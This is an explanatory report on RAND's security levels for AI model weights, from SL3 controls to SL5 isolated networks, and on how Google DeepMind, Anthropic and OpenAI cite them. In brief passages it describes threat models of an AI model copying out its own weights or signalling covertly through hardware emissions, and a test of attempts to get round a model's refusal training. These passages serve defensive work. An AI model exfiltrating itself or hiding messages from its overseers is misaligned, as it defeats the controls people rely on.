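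For the 2024 benchmark, RAND wrote its own list of controls in categories suited to AI and referred to SP 800-171 for part of the general security. The new controls are instead adapted from NIST SP 800-53, the large catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies use. Many auditors and cloud companies already know this catalogue, which should make it easier for them to check whether a company has a given control. A company that already follows SP 800-53 for its government customers could also reuse much of that work.

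The standard has 262 controls, compared with 106 entries for SL1 to SL3 in 2024. Much of the increase could come from breaking broad requirements into parts that someone can check one by one. A single 2024 entry can cover the whole of SP 800-171 or a complete insider programme, whereas the SP 800-53 catalogue divides such programmes into many controls. The higher count therefore does not mean that SL3 has become more than twice as demanding.

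RAND designed the controls to address 31 "high-feasibility" attack vectors. In the 2024 table, OC3 attackers scored above 1 on a similar number, 29 of the 38 vectors. But a score of 2 meant only a 20% to 40% chance of success, which most people would not call high. RAND may have raised some scores since 2024 or used "high-feasibility" more loosely.

The new document is also more practical about timing. RAND designed the controls for companies to introduce in stages over six to 12 months, while the 2024 benchmark gave no schedule beyond advising companies to finish one level before starting the next. Six months seems fast for a company that still gives researchers full access to the weights, because it would have to replace their tools as well as its security settings. The estimate is more plausible for companies already close to SL3.

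## What SL4 and SL5 add, and whether SL5 can be built

The SL3 benchmark depends heavily on software to restrict and record what people do with the weights. A state with dozens of zero-days may be able to take over the computers that run this software and tamper with the software. At SL4, RAND therefore wants the company to build its most critical protections into specialised hardware instead of trusting software or general-purpose hardware. This may mean setting up data centres differently.

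RAND also wants the remaining attack surface to be small enough for people to review, harden, monitor and test all of it, often by hand. This reduces productivity more than any measure at SL3. For example, devices with access to the weights may run only software that the security team trusts, normally after a thorough review. RAND thinks popular machine learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. The company would have to do a great deal of work to secure them or write its own.

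### Separating the weights from the rest of the company

An SL4 company keeps the weights only in what RAND calls protected setups. A setup can be a single server or an entire data centre, and a company can have several, each with its own copy. The company's own offices count as outside the setup, so the company's engineers have to use the same restricted connections as everyone else.

Those connections run through specialised chips that do only a few simple things, such as accept a prompt and return the model's answer. An attacker who finds a flaw in an ordinary server can often run any program on it, but a flaw in a chip that can't run arbitrary programs gives the attacker far fewer options. RAND suggests ASICs, which perform one function permanently, or FPGAs, which engineers can reconfigure. A company using FPGAs would also have to guard the reconfiguration process, because the chips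 are only as safe as that process.

Staff remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the machines and block the USB ports. Nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the machines. To make eavesdropping harder, the company also keeps the machines away from untrusted devices, windows and thin walls shared with an untrusted space. A cloud provider would have to give the developer at least a separate room. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet the SL4 rules, although a more specialised service might.

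Monitoring at SL4 also relies on hardware. An SL2 company already keeps logs that nobody is able to edit, but an intruder might get around that protection if software enforces it. At SL4 the logs can pass to a separate network through a data diode, a device that physically allows data to flow only one way. An intruder could still send false records but could not erase the traces of the break-in. A detection system also checks that every communication matches a small set of well-understood patterns. Anything else raises an alarm, and staff either add the new pattern to the set or treat it as a breach. RAND acknowledges that checking every communication this way may not be feasible for all of a company's systems.

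Software still enforces one important control, a waiting period of, for example, 24 hours before any change to the code that governs access to the weights can take effect. Without it, an attacker who controlled several employees' computers could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight.

SL4 also includes requirements for staff and investors. Staff with direct access to the weights are covered by a programme like the one the US military uses to judge who is reliable enough to work with nuclear weapons. The security team has about 100 members, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of state-level hacking groups, and it can veto product decisions. The company also vets its investors, who might otherwise press it to weaken its security.

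### How confidential computing protects weights in use

While an ordinary processor uses the weights, they are decrypted in memory, where malware or an administrator with full control of the machine can read them. Confidential computing addresses this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system.

For inference, the process works roughly like this:

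1. The processor starts the TEE and records exactly which code it has loaded.
2. It signs this record with a secret key built into the chip, a step called attestation.
3. The owner of the weights checks the signature and the code, then sends the weights in an encrypted form that only this TEE can unlock.
4. The TEE decrypts the weights, runs the model on the prompt and releases only the answer.

RAND sets three conditions for confidential computing. The trusted execution environment (TEE) must resist physical attacks, the key that unlocks the weights must never leave it, and it must run only audited, signed code that cannot output the weights or the key. Experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but RAND said in mid-2024 that it might not be ready for production use on graphics processors. Graphics processors at the time did not meet the condition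 on physical attacks.

Anthropic later published a report on the technique with Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and described it as part of a broader effort to protect its Claude models from attackers like those in RAND's report. The two companies distinguish protecting customers' data from protecting the model. Irregular called the research a critical step towards deploying powerful models with cryptographic guarantees, which suggests that work remained.

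Thiergart and colleagues found in 2026 that the commercial chips still had gaps. On NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, memory isolation and code checks depended on a TEE in the computer's central processor instead of on the AI chip itself. The manufacturers' threat models also still excluded physical attacks, so two years after RAND's report, commercial products did not meet its condition on such attacks.

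Even with signed code, an attacker who controls the host computer could run individually harmless operations in an order that leaks data, which Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. They describe two possible defences. In a research design called Ascend-CC, the chip checks that operations run in an approved sequence. The alternative is to merge the operations into larger fixed programs and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination. The second approach doesn't depend on help from the chip maker but may be harder for the developer to implement.

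Even a perfect TEE would have to send out answers, which leaves distillation possible, so RAND also asks for checks on outputs and small random changes to them.

### How fast the weights could leave

A cap on output rate is meant to slow a theft even after other defences have failed. At SL3 a company can cap just some of its interfaces. At SL4 the cap covers every continuous connection out of a protected setup, and hardware enforces it. RAND suggests using cables with limited bandwidth, which an attacker can't make faster even by controlling every computer in the setup.

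A loose cap on outbound bandwidth does little to protect the weights. A connection limited to one megabyte per second could send out a one-terabyte model in about 11.6 days, and the useful tenth of the file in about 28 hours.

RAND's example of a cap for SL4 is 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. At that rate, copying the whole file would take 20 years, and copying the useful tenth would take two. SL4 is meant to stop OC4 operations, which last about a year, so an attacker would get only half of what it needed. An OC5 operation can last for years, so the same cap would give much less protection against one. RAND says the threshold needs more research.

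The cap could be a serious problem for a company with many customers. If a million people each receive 1,000 tokens a day, at about four bytes per token as plain text, the model sends out four gigabytes a day and reaches its annual cap in less than two weeks. If RAND intends the cap to apply to each protected setup separately, the company could run about 30 of them. But an attacker who controlled all 30 could take a different part of the file from each and collect the useful tenth in less than a month. Compressing the text would help, though probably not enough for the most popular services.

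The experts may disagree about whether output limits are useful or harmful because they had different kinds of work in mind, though RAND does not explain how they reached their views. A cap would barely affect a research group that needs only test scores and short answers from the model, but it would affect a large consumer service far more. It would make training one model across several data centres almost impossible, because the sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the weights.

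RAND also warns that limits on output may become unworkable if much smaller models gain capabilities that would be dangerous to spread.

### What SL5 adds

SL5 makes much of SL4 stricter.

| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the company keeps the weights | Protected setups with a few controlled connections | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-resistant devices inside an SL4 setup |
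| Example limit on data leaving | 5% of the weights' size per year over continuous connections | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, by any route |
| Confidence in hardware | Audits of the source code of all hardware in use | Formal verification of the components that protect the weights |
| Physical security | Human and digital guards on every route in | Several armed guards at all times, and nobody works alone |
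| Software | Trusted applications only | Built in-house or backed by an extremely reliable source |
| Protection of staff | Vetting, monitoring and occasional integrity tests | Also bodyguards and counterintelligence support for senior or sensitive staff |
| Independent security layers | Four | Eight |

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification, which can rule out whole classes of mistakes that testing might miss. It does not help if the specification is wrong or if someone alters the chip at the factory. RAND therefore also asks for hardware that the company has developed itself or that highly reliable sources, such as national security agencies, have vetted and recommended.

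RAND expects training, and research that needs direct access to the weights, to take place on the completely isolated network. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves it, including paper. Approved data leaves on encrypted media that are easy to destroy, each holding at most a hundredth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes per disc, and five discs would reach the monthly limit of 50 gigabytes.

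For a model of that size, the SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 one. Fifty gigabytes a month is 600 a year, 12 times what SL4 allows over network connections, and a thief could collect the useful tenth of the weights in two months. The two limits would be equal only for a 12-terabyte model. RAND may have had larger models in mind. RAND also says that such transfers should be rare, so at SL5 the reviewers who approve each disc matter more than the limit.

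#### A vault that can run the model

An isolated network can't serve customers over the internet. For that, RAND recommends a new device based on the hardware security module (HSM), a sealed unit that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. Organisations that issue the root certificates secure websites depend on already need to keep keys extremely secret while using them constantly. RAND thinks a device that protected weights this way while using them would be far more robust than its other options.

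The weights would exist only inside this device, which could run the model and do limited kinds of fine-tuning but could not output the weights. Hardware would enforce these limits, so an attacker could not remove them just by signing a malicious program. If a developer could not train the model inside such devices, it would load the finished weights into them on the isolated network, and no other storage device that held the weights could ever leave that network.

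RAND knew of no existing device of this kind. A large model runs on many processors at once, so the devices would need to exchange data quickly without exposing it. RAND also left open how researchers could fine-tune a model without extracting its weights through the results, and whether one device should be able to copy weights to another when demand rises. The device would also not stop customers from misusing the model through its normal interface.

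#### Top-secret rooms and eight layers

RAND asks for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), which is intelligence material that officials handle in specially built rooms and that people may see only if they have clearance for that particular subject. RAND doesn't require government accreditation but says companies should consult the relevant agencies about the full specifications.

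Every system that touches the weights must meet this standard, and staff must put it ahead of keeping the service running. If a critical system fails, engineers may not connect an outside device to fix it. If someone loses a key, the company loses the data that key protects, because there is no back door for recovery.

The eight independent layers are meant to withstand an attacker who can produce zero-days and unexpected methods quickly. If an attacker has a 50% chance of beating each layer, the chance of theft is about 6% with four layers and 0.4% with eight. But if the attacker beats each layer 90% of the time, eight layers still leave a 43% chance of theft. Independence matters just as much as the strength of each layer. If there is also a 5% chance that one shared weakness, such as a common supplier, defeats every layer, the attacker with a 50% chance against each layer succeeds about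 11% of the time against four layers and 5% against eight. RAND does not list which defences should count as the eight, so a company would have to work out for itself whether its layers are independent.

### "Currently not possible"

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that implementing all its measures would probably require help from the national security community. RAND said it had left out measures that needed novel research or might not be feasible. SL5 was out of reach mostly because nobody had yet developed the necessary products, especially the vault-like devices for running models, and RAND called for more research and development on them.

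Government help matters most for hardware and people. A private company can't easily find out whether a foreign spy service has tampered with a supplier, but an intelligence agency may already know. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommended that the US Department of Commerce work with the departments of homeland security and defense to map the supply chains of AI data centres, and discourage buying components from China.

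The experts disagreed about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, and others claimed that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation. The most controversial measures were those expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture.

The first view seems hard to defend, because SL3 requires only two independent layers and the attackers in Operation Triangulation had four zero-days. The second view is harder to test, because a state that fails to steal a secret has no reason to announce the failure. Nevo points out that states have sometimes failed to get secrets they wanted, which is some evidence against the second view. But those secrets may not have been files that computers had to use constantly.

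In a later exchange on an online forum, one participant called security "state-proof" if it had an 80% to 90% chance of stopping a top-priority Chinese effort from stealing the weights within two years, and said SL5 roughly met this standard. Another, who described past work in formal security, replied that no measures, including RAND's, would achieve 80% protection for two years. This critic said RAND had left out many standard spying techniques, but did not name them. After learning that "top-priority" meant one of the year's three most prioritised cyberattacks, not one of the Chinese state's top three priorities, the critic still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in constant use.

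The participants may have been debating a stricter standard than RAND's. If a company faces three independent OC5 operations in two years, it has to stop each one about 93% of the time to have an 80% chance of stopping all three. A system that stops 60% of such operations would thwart "most" of them, as RAND's definition requires, but would stop all three only about 22% of the time. So someone could doubt that state-proof security is achievable and still accept that SL5 is.

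The critic also objected that companies would never adopt the isolation and supply-chain rules, and would instead use something much weaker and call it equivalent. This is based on one person's experience, but it is a reasonable worry about a level that costs so much and nobody can fully test.

### The Task Force's draft standard

Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology that began in March 2025. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group says that current best practice does not reach SL5 and that, without a change of course, developers will probably not reach it before AI systems can automate AI research. It wants American AI companies to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

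The resulting draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, is version 0.1 from March 2026. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, because a company can't add these quickly when they become urgent. The aim is to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, so SL5 could come too late for the situation they most want to prepare for, even if the work stays on schedule.

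The draft adds guidance to selected controls in NIST SP 800-53, the US government catalogue that RAND later used for its SL3 standard. It does not yet include most of the other controls an SL5 company would need. The team plans to build the complete version on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. It received input from about 100 people, including engineers from leading AI companies. The acknowledgements name security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the draft states that this does not imply endorsement.

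#### How the proposed system works

All SL5 work takes place on an air-gapped network, which can link several sites over encrypted connections. The network contains smaller zones called Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Each enclave stays within one building or site, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.

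Suppose an AI model is designing experiments to improve its successor. The model runs inside an enclave, where only tested and signed code can access the weights and nobody may write and run code interactively. It sends a short plan through the limited connection to the wider air-gapped network, where less capable models write the experiment's code and run it on confined machines with few privileges. This keeps code that people haven't fully reviewed away from the weights. To save capacity on the connection, the enclave can remove the model's intermediate reasoning before releasing an answer.

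The draft sets no numerical output limit. Each company is to set its own, based on the size of its model and the threat it faces, and the draft lists the threshold as an open question. This avoids the mismatch in RAND's examples but makes it easier for a company to choose a limit that suits its business.

#### Departures from the 2024 benchmark

The biggest change is that no part of the network is open to the public. RAND wanted production models to serve customers from vault-like devices. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the most valuable models will increasingly create their value through research inside the company, so their draft can cut these models off from the internet. This removes the problem RAND considered hardest to solve, but it also means that the draft offers no way to sell access to an SL5 model over the internet.

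The draft covers the weights and also research that would help a rival build a similar model, and it aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. To guard against sabotage, incoming data goes to a separate staging area, where automated tools, and sometimes people, check it for content designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no one yet knows how to detect such content reliably when a sophisticated attacker has written it.

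Some of the draft's rules look weaker than RAND's. The draft links remote offices to the air-gapped network, while the 2024 benchmark allows outside connections to its isolated network only for critical production needs. The draft protects each link with at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, but does not settle whether this would stop a capable state. It asks companies to test a sample of their AI chips before accepting them, but does not require formal verification. It also sets no number of independent security layers.

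The draft sorts every job into five sensitivity levels for staff vetting. Only people at the highest level may enter protected areas without an escort, and two of them must always be present. They are rescreened every 13 months, while RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. The draft adds intensive monitoring between screenings, so comparing the intervals alone isn't entirely fair. But privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit that monitoring, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

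The physical requirements are the most concrete part of the draft. It follows the US intelligence community's construction rules for secure rooms and bans windows except where safety codes require them. Racks that hold the weights need shielding that weakens electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. This guards against eavesdroppers and against an AI model that learns to send messages by varying the signals its own hardware gives off. The company's own security chief certifies the building, and whether this provides meaningful assurance is also an open question.

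Chip design may determine how soon SL5 can be built. Companies have to persuade manufacturers to include the necessary security features before the design is final, and Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable chips will be available in time. Their rules could also prevent a developer from training one model across distant sites. As a speculative alternative, they suggest that couriers could carry the training updates between sites once a day.

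### RAND's design for inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, describes facilities that only run finished models and are protected to SL5. It states that developers can build them now with proven technologies. This does not directly contradict the 2024 verdict, because the new design handles much less. It leaves out training, its software is fixed, its connections are limited and few people can enter.

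The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes to control which way information flows. Questions must go in and answers must come out, so the facility presumably needs separate one-way channels for each. Formally verified protocols govern any exchange of information between parts. The designers work from the overall concept down to the circuits and include only the features the facility needs, which keeps the critical parts small enough to verify.

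In 2024 RAND hoped that models could be run at SL5 on a new kind of sealed device, which did not exist at the time. The 2026 strategy applies similar principles, such as minimal functions and verified components, to an entire data centre. It also aims to protect the model's integrity and the confidentiality of users' data, which the earlier report largely did not cover.

RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says their operating constraints make them unsuitable for general use. Most commercial services change their software often and have to reach customers everywhere. A government analyst who needs a reliable model for classified work could tolerate the restrictions much more easily.

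The facility can protect only the copies of a model that it holds. If the developer trained the model in a less secure data centre, a thief could have taken the weights before they reached the facility, or could take another copy later. To protect the model throughout its life, a developer would need something like the Task Force's enclaves for training as well.

Nobody appears to have built either system. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, and the Task Force lists working prototypes among its planned products. The individual technologies may well be proven, as RAND says, but no one has published a test of them working together. Such a test could expose flaws, but it could hardly confirm that a system meets SL5, because no company can hire a test team with a thousand experts, a billion dollars and the access a state builds up over decades.

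## How AI developers use the levels

Developers have used RAND's levels mainly to describe how much security future models should have, and seldom to rate the security of their current models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level, modelled on RAND's, for each of several dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to SL4, but only in its advice to the whole industry. The detailed list of security controls in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not mention RAND's levels.

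| Developer | Capability that triggers the requirement | RAND level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation | "2+", based on SL2 | Recommended minimum for the whole field |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than in the past because of the model | 3 | Recommended minimum for the whole field |
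| Google DeepMind | Full automation of any Google team that improves AI | 4 | Recommended minimum for the whole field |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Roughly SL4 | Advice to the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
| Anthropic | Automation or dramatic acceleration of top research teams | Roughly SL4 | Advice to the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
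| OpenAI | "High" capability in a tracked area | None | OpenAI's own list of required controls |

None of these is an unconditional promise to reach a RAND level. But at least one other published framework requires security that meets RAND's SL3 goals as a minimum, and stronger security for riskier models.

### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one if, without safeguards, its abilities could lead to severe harm. Google recommends only Level 3 for models that speed up AI research because it expects the acceleration to come from many models built into a company's workflows, so a thief with only the weights would gain less. For models that can automate the research entirely, it wants "exceptional security" despite the cost, because a thief with enough computing power could quickly reach much more dangerous capabilities.

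Google DeepMind can continue developing or releasing a model that has reached a threshold even if the weights lack the recommended protection, provided it judges by other means that their security is adequate, for example because it at least matches what other companies apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Google justifies this flexibility by arguing that its recommendations will do little for society unless the whole field follows them. Suppose three developers hold equally capable models, and each has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is then about 27%. That falls to about 20% if one developer cuts its risk to 1%, and to about 3% if all three do. So Google is right that one company acting alone achieves much less than all of them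 acting together. But a fall from 27% to 20% is still worthwhile, and a rule that lets each company match its competitors also lets all of them wait for someone else to move first.

Google may also leave the choice of specific measures until a model reaches a threshold. It sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model is approaching one, and says that its security may often exceed the recommended levels. The warning would have to come early, because RAND's 2026 standard for SL3 gave companies six to 12 months to put its controls in place, and SL4 depends on specialised hardware.

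The references to RAND appeared gradually. Google DeepMind (2024) published its first framework on 17 May 2024, 13 days before RAND announced its final report. Google DeepMind (2025) added a recommended security level for each threshold in February 2025. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, the main security change in that version was a higher bar for misuse risks, the new Level 2+. Google also introduced a lower tier of thresholds that April, for risks that are significant but not yet severe. It recommends no particular security level for this tier and only has to judge that the security is adequate.

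Google DeepMind explains in a footnote that its levels follow the goals and principles of RAND's levels, not the benchmarks, and quotes RAND's caveat about the benchmarks in support. An outsider therefore can't check Google DeepMind against RAND's list of controls.

### What Level 2+ would stop

Google's level 2+ has no counterpart in RAND's scale, so placing it requires comparing the attackers Google has in mind with RAND's categories. Google describes 2+ as SL2 with extra measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". It gives separate reasons for recommending 2+ for each kind of misuse, and these mention other attackers.

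| Attackers Google mentions | Closest RAND category | RAND level that should stop them | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | OC3 (insider threats) | SL3 | SL2, Google's baseline, need not stop any insider |
| Well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state | OC3 (cybercrime syndicates) | SL3 | Google gives no headcount or budget, and a very large group would be OC4 |
| Groups with low to medium resources that want help with weapons | OC1 or OC2 | SL1 or SL2 | The thief and the eventual user may be different people |
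| Well-resourced states that want a model for cyberattacks | OC4 or OC5 | SL4 or SL5 | Google recommends 2+ anyway, because of the cost of more |

The extra measures in 2+ address insiders and well-funded criminals, the two halves of OC3, so 2+ should be equivalent to SL3. But Google's stated reason for not recommending more security for models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is that the people who would gain the most are unlikely to threaten its weights "at the level of OC3 groups". By that reasoning, SL2 would be enough.

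These two positions are compatible if Google regards OC3 attackers as unlikely but still worth some precautions. It says the extra measures are "designed to address risks" from such attackers, which is a weaker claim than RAND's definition of SL3, a system that "can likely thwart" them.

The argument about weapons has a weakness, however, because the people who steal the weights may not be the ones who use them. A criminal group could sell a copy, or an angry employee could publish one, which a group with no hacking ability could then download. As an example of insider risk, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force mentioned in *Security* an engineer who had left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Weights are much harder to carry away than documents, but that depends on the controls around them.

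Google's examples of 2+ measures include a dedicated insider risk team, background checks for people with sensitive access, tests by teams that imitate advanced persistent threats, and round-the-clock incident response. RAND's SL3 benchmark has similar measures, except for round-the-clock response, which RAND already requires at SL2. Google also wants to process untrusted inputs in isolated environments and check training data for tampering, a form of sabotage that RAND left out of its 2024 report.

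Level 2+ seems to lack most of the protection that SL3 puts directly around the weights. Google's notes on its Level 3 mention measures to prevent "unilateral access" and data exfiltration, which suggests that 2+ does not require them. At a company that only just met 2+, a researcher who had passed the background check might still be able to copy the weights without anyone else's approval. At SL3, RAND calls for several people to approve each copy, backed by two independent security layers. Google's lists are examples, and its actual systems may well do more.

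Google's 2+ is therefore best described as aimed at SL3's attackers but using only roughly half of SL3's controls, those that screen and monitor people. RAND has no half-levels, so a system that probably would not stop an OC3 operation is at SL2, however many extra controls it has. Google's label is accurate about this, but it could mislead a reader who took the "+" to mean that the system would stop criminals and insiders.

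For cyberattacks, by contrast, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, which in RAND's terms points to SL4 at least. It recommends 2+ because it expects defenders to automate their own work and society to adapt after a theft, and so thinks more security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. RAND leaves room for this kind of judgement, since it does not say which level a given model needs. But the resulting level reflects how much harm Google expects from a theft and how much it is willing to give up to prevent one, as well as who might attempt it.

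### Anthropic's move from its own plans to advice

Anthropic has a separate scale of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, whose numbers are easy to confuse with RAND's. An ASL covers both security and safeguards against misuse by customers, so a model under ASL-3 protection is not necessarily at SL3. Anthropic (2023) first proposed the scale in September 2023 and put a revised version into effect in October 2024. According to the record of that version, models at the time required ASL-2 standards, and ASL-3 applied to models with more dangerous capabilities, such as help with developing weapons or autonomous research.

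In its original policy, Anthropic said that it would publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures after the RAND report came out. A critic who later compared the old and new ASL-3 standards complained that the list had never appeared.

Those early versions rested on what Anthropic calls conditional, or if-then, commitments. If a model passed a certain capability level, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, changed this by separating the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from its more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

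The July 2026 version mentions SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic thinks adequate protection would "likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself commits to protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 measures, but it doesn't give a RAND level for that commitment, so readers cannot tell how large the gap is between its own plan and its advice to the industry.

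Anthropic makes a firmer commitment for one situation. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, in line with its advice to the industry. It says it will delay development as needed until it has this argument or no longer has a significant lead. Anthropic itself would judge whether it has such a model and such evidence.

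The attackers in Anthropic's advice do not quite fit SL4 either. Anthropic advises developers of models that automate research to show that theft of the weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even from users "backed by top-tier states". SL4 covers only the ordinary operations of such states. A model that could do the work of a top research team seems like an obvious target for a top-priority operation, which would require SL5.

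Anthropic qualifies its advice by saying that the level should depend on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, so SL4 might be enough if the leading states were all part of one. It may also have chosen SL4 because RAND had described SL5 as impossible for now, though that is a guess. The company still plans ambitious research projects on security against "the world's best-resourced attackers", which sounds like OC5.

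At the lower end, for models that could help people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic tells developers to guard against "opportunistic theft" by individuals and fairly small teams. RAND also uses the word "opportunistic" in its name for OC2, "professional opportunistic efforts". That would make SL2 the closest level, but Anthropic does not say so, and its own controls may go further than SL2.

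### OpenAI's own list

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI promised in general terms to ensure that security was "appropriately tailored" to any model with a high or critical level of risk, to prevent exfiltration. The second version, from April 2025, lists specific practices that OpenAI requires for models with High capability, meaning those that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

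OpenAI wants several overlapping defences, Zero Trust, strictly limited access, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call at all hours, and regular checks by outside auditors. Many of these practices resemble RAND's controls for SL2 and SL3. But OpenAI leaves out the details that make RAND's list demanding, such as how many people may have access, how quickly staff must fix a known flaw, and how many defences must be independent. It describes the attackers only as "external and internal adversaries".

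OpenAI uses established general standards instead of RAND's levels. These include ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security; FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services; and NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue on which RAND based its 2026 controls for SL3. OpenAI could therefore adopt the new RAND standard without much change to the standards it follows. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, also gives no RAND level. It describes encryption of the weights, approval by several people, limits on how fast anyone can use the interface to the weights, and restricted outgoing connections.

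The omission matters more now that OpenAI may have a model at Critical, its highest level of concern. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed better protection and encryption of the weights among the measures OpenAI had begun introducing. Eleven days later, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

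OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It said Astra could cause severe cyber harm if malicious people used it or if the model took unauthorised actions itself. OpenAI's safeguards against malicious users include training Astra to refuse harmful requests. In a test of attempts to get around this training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. A thief with the weights could remove that training, but OpenAI does not discuss theft in the announcement.

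Astra also found and used two zero-days during one evaluation. A criminal group that stole such a model might therefore gain one of the advantages that now separate states from criminals. This is an inference from OpenAI's tests, and finding flaws in a test is easier than using them against a defended company, but it is still a reason for OpenAI to say which attackers Astra's security is meant to stop. OpenAI may be protecting the weights very well, but outsiders can't compare its aims with Google's unless it names a level or describes the attackers.

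### Why the scale spread

The best-supported explanation for developers' use of the levels is that they had promised to protect their weights before they had a common way to describe how well they were protected. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists model weight security among the themes that early company policies shared. Anthropic was already waiting for RAND's report in 2023. Google DeepMind acknowledges that RAND did not design the levels for the risk that a model might copy out its own weights, but applies them to that risk because they are "the most useful reference in this area". This is the closest any of these companies comes to explaining why it uses the levels.

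OpenAI had the same need as Google and Anthropic but met it with general standards, so RAND's scale was evidently convenient rather than indispensable. The scale probably suited Google and Anthropic better because their policies already had graded capability thresholds, and it is easy to attach a graded security scale to those.

RAND's panel may also have encouraged companies to adopt the levels, since 14 of its 32 experts were senior staff at leading AI companies. People who had commented on the benchmarks would have known them well and might have recommended them to colleagues. Companies would also have found it harder to accept a scale that ignored how they work. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the make-up of the panel, and neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic mentions it as a reason. The top level was still out of reach for all of the companies, so consulting their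 staff did not produce a scale that made their security look good.

The levels also have the advantage of providing a shared vocabulary. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, says the framework helps security teams update their plans and helps policymakers understand how to discuss security with AI companies. Irregular has an interest in saying so, but the way people use the levels supports the claim. Anthropic can write "SL4" to tell governments what security it thinks dangerous models need, and the term also indicates what kind of attackers that security is meant to stop. The shared vocabulary is less useful for Google's "Level 2+", since readers have to check Google's own text to learn what the "+" means.

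Companies probably also refer to the levels because doing so commits them to little. Google adopts the goals without the benchmarks and keeps the right to decide that other security is adequate, and Anthropic lists SL4 as a recommendation. If RAND had insisted on its full list of controls, fewer companies would presumably have cited the framework. Widespread use of the vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that companies have improved their security.

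### How far developers have got

Developers do not appear to have published their own RAND levels, and the public estimates come from other people. In a talk on 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. She stressed that no one had stated this publicly. She knows the companies well because the SL5 Task Force works with them, but she did not name any or give evidence for individual companies.

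Another of her remarks suggests that the lower group was quite far behind. She said in *Security* that companies sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. A company that did this would miss RAND's SL2 benchmark, no matter how many SL3 controls it had.

The later *Financial Times* report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 is roughly consistent with Thiergart's estimate. The two may not be independent, since the small group of people who work on security at AI companies could have informed both. Neither the report nor Thiergart specifies whether the estimate refers to RAND's definitions or its benchmarks, which could make a large difference.

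If both estimates are right, the companies they describe were near the level Google recommends for models that speed up AI research, but well short of SL4, the level Google and Anthropic think the industry will need for models that automate that research.

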